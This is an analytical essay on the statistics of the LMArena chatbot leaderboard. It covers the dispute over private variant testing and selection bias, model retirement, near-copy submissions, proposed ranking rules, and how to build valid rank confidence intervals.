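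*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private variants from Meta on the main board in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. These attributions rely on the models' own statements about their origin, which can be wrong, so some may be mistaken. Another 14 variants remained unidentified. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants made one model public, and it took second place.

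LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. A separate document, *Feedback on Figure 7*, presents simulations in LMArena's defence. It is unsigned, but LMArena probably wrote it, because it matches the technical analysis that the official reply refers to.

| Disputed point | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private tests | An unstated policy favours a few companies | Rules public since March 2024; any company may test as many variants as capacity allows; Cohere tested nine in early 2025 |
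| Gain from picking the best variant | About 50 points from 20 variants in the main text, 100 points from 10 in a summary box | About 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and zero in the long run |
| Two identical submissions | Scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four models in between | The intervals overlap, so the difference is noise |
| Share of the data | 61.4% for proprietary models, 8.9% for fully open-source ones | 40.9% for open models |
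| Share of battles | Up to 34% of a day's battles for one model from Google or OpenAI, 3.3% for one from Reka | The best models appear more often, to improve the user experience |
| Training on Arena data | Win rate on a test of Arena prompts rises from 23.5% to 49.9% | The test has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it isn't Arena |

The dispute about data shares is mostly about how to classify models. Singh and colleagues count models with public weights but restrictive licences separately from fully open-source models, and put their share at 29.7%. The two groups together make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

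LMArena also promised in its reply that a future policy would state explicitly that all companies may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. Letting all companies do this still helps large companies more, since they have more variants to test.

The 34% figure is a maximum of noisy numbers, taken from the busiest day of each provider's busiest model in samples of 100 to 200 battles a day. Still, chance can't explain a tenfold difference. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, unequal exposure affects the scores only by changing their precision, but it also gives some companies more conversations that show what Arena's visitors ask and like.

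To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their training: none, 30% and 70%. The table shows their win rates against another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the version with the most Arena data scored 65.9%, slightly below the 66.5% scored by the version with none. These results make it plausible that a company can train for Arena's prompts without improving a model generally, although LMArena is right that the experiment didn't measure Arena scores. A higher Arena score gained this way would be a correct estimate of what Arena's visitors prefer, but a worse guide to other uses.

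### How much does picking the best variant add?

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B, and the copies received scores 17 points apart, each with an interval of about ±21 points. The standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so LMArena is right that the result is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from this noise, because with intervals this wide, the better of two identical copies scores about 6 points above its true strength on average. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 38 points apart, or 2.2 standard errors, so they probably differed in strength.

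Suppose 50 identical variants each receive 3,000 votes in even matches against precisely measured opponents. Each score then has a standard error of 347.4/√3,000 = 6.34 points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant should score 6.34 × 2.25 ≈ 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points because it approximates 2.25 as √(2 ln 50) = 2.80, which is too large for 50 variants. LMArena's simulation gave 11 points, a little below the exact figure.

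| Identical variants | Expected excess with 1,000 votes each | Expected excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The much larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation arise because their variants really differ in strength. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the result depends entirely on the spread they assumed, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. We can separate the two effects. If the variants' true strengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ and the votes add noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, then on average a share

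$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

of the winner's lead over the average variant is real, and the rest is luck. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, this gives the following split.

| Spread of true strengths (standard deviation) | Winner's expected lead over the average variant | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 points | 0 | 14 |
| 5 points | 18 points | 7 | 11 |
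| 20 points | 47 points | 43 | 4 |

Large gains from private testing are therefore possible, but they consist mostly of real differences in what visitors prefer. Singh and colleagues describe the whole gain as leaderboard inflation, which is misleading for the last row. They also argue that picking the best variant violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions, but each variant's own estimate remains valid. The bias comes from publishing only the highest one. If Arena published all 50 scores, an analyst could estimate the spread of true strengths and shrink the winner's score accordingly. This is a good argument for their recommendation that Arena publish every variant's score.

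A real advantage on Arena also doesn't guarantee a better product, as Llama 4 showed. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested variant was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". The variant's score may have been accurate, but it didn't apply to the standard model. Under the current rules, a company that publishes a score before the official release has to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

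*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports larger effects, with expected gains of 32 to 56 points from choosing the best of 27 variants. These estimates come from resampling only 4,676 Arena matches. The paper also reports that the median model has 3,464 votes when it joins the leaderboard. With that many votes, the best of 27 identical variants would gain only about 12 points by luck.

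Readers of a leaderboard usually don't know how many variants a company tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines how many it would take before a claim no longer holds up. The Bonferroni correction, a simple safeguard, divides the permitted error probability by the number of variants. The lead must then exceed 1.96 standard errors for one variant, 2.58 for five and 3.02 for twenty. The paper's audit of an archived leaderboard unconnected with Arena found one contested claim that holds up if the provider tried five variants but not if it tried twenty.

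### What fresh votes remove

Luck in a private test doesn't affect the votes that visitors cast after the release, so a score based only on those new votes has no selection effect, however many variants the company tried. If Arena pools old and new votes, the effect fades gradually. Suppose the best of 50 identical variants starts with 3,000 test votes and a score 14 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, the pooled score is still about 9 points too high, and after 27,000 it is 1.4 points too high.

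Discarding the test votes makes the estimate less precise. The interval is ±15 points with the 2,000 fresh votes alone, compared with ±10 for the pooled 5,000. Discarding them is reasonable when a company has tested dozens of variants, but unnecessary when it has tested a single model and would have released it regardless of the results.

In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every privately tested model but no longer specifies a number of votes. Neither rule requires Arena to drop the test votes. Arena has restricted scores to later votes at least once, in July 2026, when it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards to count only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog.

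Fresh votes would remove only the effect of luck. The 43 points of real difference in the last row of the table above would remain, and any advantage from training a model to suit Arena's visitors would too.

### Models that leave

Arena may retire a model when it is no longer publicly accessible, when a newer version exists, or when several companies offer cheaper models with higher Arena scores. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although the official list of retired models included only 47. The share that had left was somewhat higher for models with public weights (88%) than for proprietary models (80%). Arena now keeps a public list of all models retired from battles.

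Retiring models for low scores biases the scores of retired models downward. If a model's score is too low by chance, Arena may retire it before more votes can correct the error. If the score is too high, the model stays in battles and later votes correct it. The retirement rule uses recorded votes, so this is a case of adaptive sampling, and the bias becomes small when models have many votes before they leave.

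A change in what visitors ask is more serious, because votes from before the change can't correct for it. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Suppose a model matches its rivals in English but is 100 points weaker in other languages. Its average deficit would grow from about 24 points to about 44 over this period. If the arena retired it early in the period, its score would be about 20 points too high by the end. If the model were instead stronger in other languages, its score would be too low.

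Singh and colleagues simulated a more extreme case with four models and two tasks. Model B beat D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. When battles shifted from the first task to the second and D retired halfway through, the final ranking changed completely. B and C moved up because they no longer faced D on the task where it beat them. The simulated win rates were far more lopsided than those of leading models on Arena, so the example shows that retirement can change a ranking but not how often it does.

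### Near-copies on the public board

A company can also benefit from luck without private tests, by releasing several near-identical models and letting the public see whichever ranks highest. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that a company wants to be first on some leaderboard, such as the one for all models or the one for models with public weights.

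An extra copy of a model gives the company another draw from the same distribution of errors, but it also adds a competitor for every other model. Hays and colleagues prove that the effect of the added competitor is at most of order $1/\sqrt s$, where *s* is the number of votes per pair. If a model has a real chance of coming first, and its company isn't already certain to win, an extra copy therefore raises the company's chance of first place once there are enough models and votes. In the simplest case, ten companies have one equally good model each and a 10% chance of first place. If one of them submits five copies, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

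They also simulated votes, taking Arena's published scores of 1 January 2026 as the true strengths and giving each pair of models its board's average number of votes. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger on boards with at most 30 votes per pair, such as those for coding and expert prompts, and for models whose scores lie close to many others. The better of two copies scores about half a standard error too high on average, which is enough to pass several models when scores are close together.

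Fresh votes don't solve this problem on a public board, because whichever copy is ahead at the moment counts as the company's best model. The selection continues for as long as the copies stay, and the gain from it shrinks only as the standard errors do. Fresh votes do solve the problem for private tests, because the company picks a winner once and later votes are independent of that choice.

Real votes also depart from the Bradley-Terry model when near-copies compete. In 1.8 million Arena votes, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*) found that battles between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. They attribute this to visitors comparing such models on the few details in which they differ. The two scores would therefore understate how clearly a company's new version beats its old one. Correcting for this hardly changes the order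 of the leaderboard.

To deal with copies, Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company ranks its own models, and the arena then lowers each model's score to the lowest estimate among that model and those its company ranked above it. If a company ranks copy 1 above copy 2, and the votes give them 1,495 and 1,503 points, both end up with 1,495. The company's best score is always the estimate for the model it ranked first, so it gains nothing if the votes happen to overrate a lower-ranked copy. The arena needs to know which company is behind each model, but not which models are copies.

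If companies rank their models correctly, the rule never increases the largest error on the board, but it does push some scores down. If an honest company has two different models that are equally strong, each with a standard error of 5 points, the one it ranks second will score about 3 points too low on average. With ten such models, the one it ranks last will score about 8 points too low.

A company may also have a reason to misreport which of its models is better. Suppose its best model is proprietary and has no chance of leading the overall board, while a slightly weaker open model, one with public weights, could lead the board for open models. An unlucky score for the proprietary model would lower the open model's score, so the company would do better to rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues show that applying the rule within each board separately removes this incentive. For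 companies that don't know which of their models is better, they suggest private tests whose votes don't count towards the public score, or a version of the rule that ignores the company's ranking wherever the confidence intervals no longer overlap.

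## Which claims about rank can the votes support?

Companies compete for places on a leaderboard, but the theory so far concerns scores and the gaps between them. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are stronger, so on Arena's text board it depends on the signs of 426 gaps. Precise estimates of these gaps don't guarantee a reliable rank. A change of a tenth of a point in a model's strength usually doesn't affect its rank, but if the model passes a rival, its rank changes by a whole place.

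The usual large-sample argument fails at these jumps in rank because it approximates the quantity of interest by a straight line near the true value, and a straight line can't approximate a step. If two models are equally strong, their estimated order is a coin toss no matter how many votes are collected.

Bootstrapping the ranks means redrawing the votes many times and reporting the range in which a model's rank usually falls. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against this because the intervals are too short when items are nearly tied. Suppose ten models are a hundredth of a point apart, and their estimated scores have independent errors of about ten points. We can then learn almost nothing about the order from the votes, so a valid 95% interval has to include nearly every rank from 1 to 10. But the bootstrap treats the estimated scores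 as the true ones. It gives the model that happens to come out on top an interval of about 1 to 7, although that model's true rank is 8, 9 or 10 three times in ten.

### Arena's rank spread

Arena avoids this problem by working with score intervals. Since Arena changed its ranking method in November 2025, each model has had a raw rank, which is simply its position by score, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank it could plausibly have. If model *M*'s score interval runs from $L_M$ to $U_M$, Arena's rule is

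$$\text{best}=1+\#\{j: L_j>U_M\},\qquad \text{worst}=1+\#\{j\neq M: U_j>L_M\}$$

where # counts the models that meet the condition. The best rank assumes that *M* is at the top of its interval and all other models are at the bottom of theirs. The worst rank assumes the reverse. Some rows from Arena's text board show how this works.

| Raw rank | Company | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
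| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 10 | Meta | 1,497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

The leader's interval starts at 1,516 points, and two other models have intervals that reach higher than that, so the leader's worst rank is 3. The width of a rank spread also depends on how many models have similar scores. The models in second and tenth place both have intervals of ±5 points, but the second-place model's spread covers 3 ranks and the tenth-place model's covers 18, because many more models have scores near 1,497.

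Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a loose definition. The leader and the Anthropic model in fourth place count as tied because both spreads include rank 3, even though their score intervals don't overlap and so don't allow the Anthropic model to overtake the leader. The leader can drop to third only if the other Google model and Meta's model both pass it, while the Anthropic model can reach third only behind both Google models.

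### Overlapping intervals can hide a clear difference

Suppose A scores 1,500 points and B scores 1,491, each with an interval of ±6. The intervals, 1,494 to 1,506 and 1,485 to 1,497, overlap, so Arena's rule doesn't separate the models. Within these intervals, however, B can be stronger only if A's score is too high and B's is too low. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance. If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the interval for the gap is ±√(6² + 6²) = ±8.5 points. The 9-point gap is therefore significant at the 5% level, although Arena's rule would require a gap of 12 points.

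In the table, too, Meta's third-place model has a rank spread that includes first place. But it trails the leader, a Google model, by 15 ± 12 points and the other Google model by 11 ± 8, assuming independent errors. Someone who had picked either pair in advance could conclude that Google's model is stronger.

Independence is a reasonable assumption on a large board with an even schedule, where the correlation between two models' errors is only −1/426. It can be far off on a small or unevenly sampled board. In the earlier example, new models X and Y met each other 900 times and older models only 100 times each, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Each score has an interval of ±49 points, but the interval for their gap is only ±22. A 40-point lead would therefore be highly significant, yet Arena's rule would not separate the two models until they were 99 points apart.

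The errors in two models' estimated strengths can also be negatively correlated. If two groups of models rarely meet and the votes happen to make one group's estimates too high, they make the other group's too low. A gap between the groups is then less certain than the formula for independent errors suggests. Arena's rule is still safe for a single pair, because the standard error of a gap cannot exceed the sum of the two models' standard errors.

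Another weakness is that score intervals, unlike gaps, depend on the choice of zero point. Suppose an analyst set the zero at an old model whose score has an interval of ±8, with errors independent of those for A and B. The intervals for A and B would widen from ±6 to ±10, and their rank spreads could widen too, even though the votes and the interval for the gap between A and B would stay the same.

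### Hundreds of gaps at once

Treating every gap as a separate test would produce too many false claims, because on average about 21 of 427 separate 95% intervals will miss their targets. A claim about a whole ranking needs simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% probability of all containing their targets.

LMArena's software computes an individual interval for each model. If 51 models were equally strong and had independent errors of the same size, a given model's interval would fail to overlap with at least one of the other 50 about 13% of the time. At least one pair of intervals among the 51 would fail to overlap about 80% of the time. LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that ranking models technically requires simultaneous intervals, but it also reported individual ones because the correction made the intervals wider.

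The required gap therefore depends on the claim. The following thresholds apply to a board of 427 models with independent errors and intervals of ±6 points each.

| Claim | Standard errors of the gap | Points |
|---|---|---|
| One model beats another, both named in advance | 1.96 | 8.5 |
| Arena's intervals don't overlap | 2.77 | 12.0 |
| All gaps between one named model and the rest | 3.61 | 15.6 |
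| All 90,951 gaps on the board | 4.89 | 21.2 |

Arena's rule is too strict for a pair that a reader named in advance and too lenient for a whole ranking. A Bonferroni correction for the number of gaps would require 3.85 standard errors for the gaps that involve one model and 5.01 for all the gaps on the board. The thresholds in the table are slightly lower because they account for correlations between gaps. For example, all 426 gaps that involve one model share the error in that model's score.

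### From gaps to a valid rank interval

*Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) describes how to turn simultaneous intervals for the gaps in strength between a model *M* and every other model into an interval for *M*'s rank. If *a* models are stronger than *M* across their whole interval, and *b* models are weaker across theirs, then the interval for *M*'s rank runs from 1 + *a* to *n* − *b*, where *n* is the number of models. Whenever all the gap intervals contain the true gaps, the rank interval contains *M*'s true rank. The method works even though ranks change in jumps, because it never has to approximate the distribution of the rank itself.

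The thresholds in the table assume that all scores are equally precise and have independent errors. On a real board, the analyst can find the right threshold with a multiplier bootstrap. Let $\hat\varphi_j(t)$ be the estimated contribution of vote *t* to the error in gap *j*, centred so that the contributions average zero, and let $\hat\sigma_j$ be its standard deviation. The analyst draws a random number $\xi_t$ from a standard bell curve for each vote and computes

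$$T^*=\max_j\left|\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\xi_t\,\frac{\hat\varphi_j(t)}{\hat\sigma_j}\right|$$

where *n* is now the number of votes. This simulates the largest error among all the gaps, measured in standard errors. After many repetitions with new random numbers, the 95th percentile of $T^*$ gives the threshold. Each vote has a single random number that multiplies its contributions to all gaps, so the simulated errors have the same correlations as the real ones. The analyst doesn't need to refit the model or write down a covariance matrix with billions of entries.

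*Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) uses this bootstrap with spectral scores and adds one-sided bounds. These bounds are enough to rule out that a model belongs near the top, and they require a slightly smaller score gap. With a Bonferroni correction, for example, the threshold for one model's rank falls from 3.85 to 3.68 standard errors.

Sparse data can be a problem for these methods. According to *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), an earlier guarantee for the multiplier bootstrap required a growing number of results from each set of items compared. The paper replaces the multiplier bootstrap with one that simulates results from the fitted model and works with one result per sampled pair. The analyst can compute a rank interval for one model, several, or all, but must choose which before looking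 at the results, because picking the current leader from the board and then asking whether it is really first implicitly compares all the models.

### Ranks within categories

Low Rank for Rank, a method from May 2026, applies these ideas to category boards. It makes the same low-rank assumption as Li and colleagues' method.

The method begins with a fit that favours tables with few factors, which keeps the total squared error small. But the error for one model can still be large, and a single badly overrated model can push another out of the top ten. The method therefore refines the fit by re-estimating each model's skills and then each category's weights. Each step is an ordinary logistic regression. The first step accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, estimated from separate votes, so that a model with easy opponents doesn't look strong.

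They prove that after this refinement the largest error in the table is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where *d* is the larger of the number of models and the number of categories. Li and colleagues had assumed that such an estimate was available. If no score is wrong by more than ε, any two models whose true scores are more than 2ε apart will be ranked in the right order. Only models whose true scores are within 2ε of the cutoff can then be wrongly included in or left out of the top *K*, where the cutoff is the midpoint between the true scores in places *K* and *K* + 1.

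The theorem doesn't give a usable value of ε, because its constant is unknown. It also requires the number of votes to exceed a multiple of *d* times at least the seventh power of a logarithm. Even if the multiplier were one, a board of 427 models would need tens of trillions of votes. The proof therefore shows how errors shrink as data accumulate, but only experiments can show whether the method works with realistic numbers of votes.

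The researchers compute rank intervals without relying on ε. They estimate the gaps between models with the one-step estimator, keep every vote's contribution to each gap, and run the multiplier bootstrap, either for one category or for all categories together. With 427 models and ten categories there are 909,510 gaps, but covering all ten categories at once raises the Bonferroni threshold only from 5.01 standard errors for one category to 5.43, which widens the intervals by 8%.

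For a chosen *K*, a model counts as in the top *K* if the worst rank in its interval is *K* or better, outside if the best rank is worse than *K*, and unresolved otherwise. A model with a rank interval of 4 to 9 is in the top ten and outside the top three, but whether it is in the top five is unresolved.

The guarantee requires the same overlap as the weighted version of Li and colleagues' estimator. All categories and pairs must have comparable sampling probabilities, and the analyst must know them. Arena's text board violates the first condition because of its retired models. The theory also assumes that votes are independent draws from a fixed schedule, so it doesn't cover an arena that chooses pairs based on earlier votes.

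### How many verdicts can the method reach?

Sharing votes across categories reduced the estimation error and narrowed the rank intervals compared with separate Bradley-Terry fits, both on simulated votes and on Arena data. The improvements were largest when votes were scarce.

The test on the Arena data was whether Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in the top ten in each of ten categories. It used between 20% and 100% of the votes, with 200 trials for each share. The table shows how often each method reached a verdict, either in or out of the top ten, and the average width of the rank interval.

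| Share of votes | Resolved, low-rank | Resolved, separate fits | Width, low-rank | Width, separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 4% | 17.4 | 23.2 |
| 30% | 43% | 12% | 12.7 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 74% | 27% | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| 100% | 87% | 61% | 6.7 | 9.1 |

With half the votes, the low-rank method resolved more cases than separate fits did with all the votes. But Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in most categories, so it was usually far from the cutoff. The method would probably resolve fewer cases for models ranked around tenth.

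The intervals from separate fits contained the reference rank in every trial, which suggests that they were wider than necessary. Coverage for the low-rank method fell from 99.8% with a fifth of the votes to 95.8% with all of them. Coverage above 95% is still adequate, but the decline may be a concern, because any bias from the low-rank assumption matters more as the intervals narrow. Nobody knows the models' true ranks, so the researchers could only measure coverage against ranks derived from Arena's votes, and this would miss any error that the reference ranks share with the intervals.

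On analytical prompts, fitting each category separately never certified Gemini 2.5 Pro as a top-ten model, because its rank interval was always more than ten places wide. The low-rank method certified it in every trial with the full data. That result depended on votes from other categories, so it could be wrong if Gemini 2.5 Pro had an unusual weakness on analytical prompts that the shared factors didn't capture.

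### What should "unresolved" mean to someone choosing a model?

An unresolved verdict means that the votes are compatible with either model being stronger. It isn't evidence that the two models are equally good, and the order of their scores is still the best guess. Readers can use the interval for the gap between the scores to decide whether the uncertainty matters.

On one of Arena's charts of score against price, Claude Fable 5 has 1,506 points and costs $40 per million tokens, while Muse Spark 1.2 has 1,500 points and costs $3.50. If each score has an independent interval of ±5 points, which is typical near the top of the board, the gap is 6 ± 7 points, too uncertain to establish which model ranks higher. But Claude Fable 5 is unlikely to lead by more than 13 points, and a 13-point lead would mean winning 52 of 100 battles against Muse Spark 1.2. A buyer who cares about the average preference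 of Arena's users can therefore choose the cheaper model without knowing the order.

On a board for a single category, the votes can leave the order of two models unresolved without showing that the difference between them is small. If both have the same score, each with an independent interval of ±25 points, either could be 35 points stronger and win 55 of 100 battles. A buyer with much at stake should therefore run their own tasks on both models.

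A resolved difference may also be too small to justify a higher price. GLM-5.3 Flash has 1,475 points, 31 fewer than Claude Fable 5. With intervals of ±5 points, that gap counts as resolved even when all 90,951 pairs are compared. Yet Claude Fable 5 would win only about 54 of 100 battles between the two, and it costs 190 times as much.
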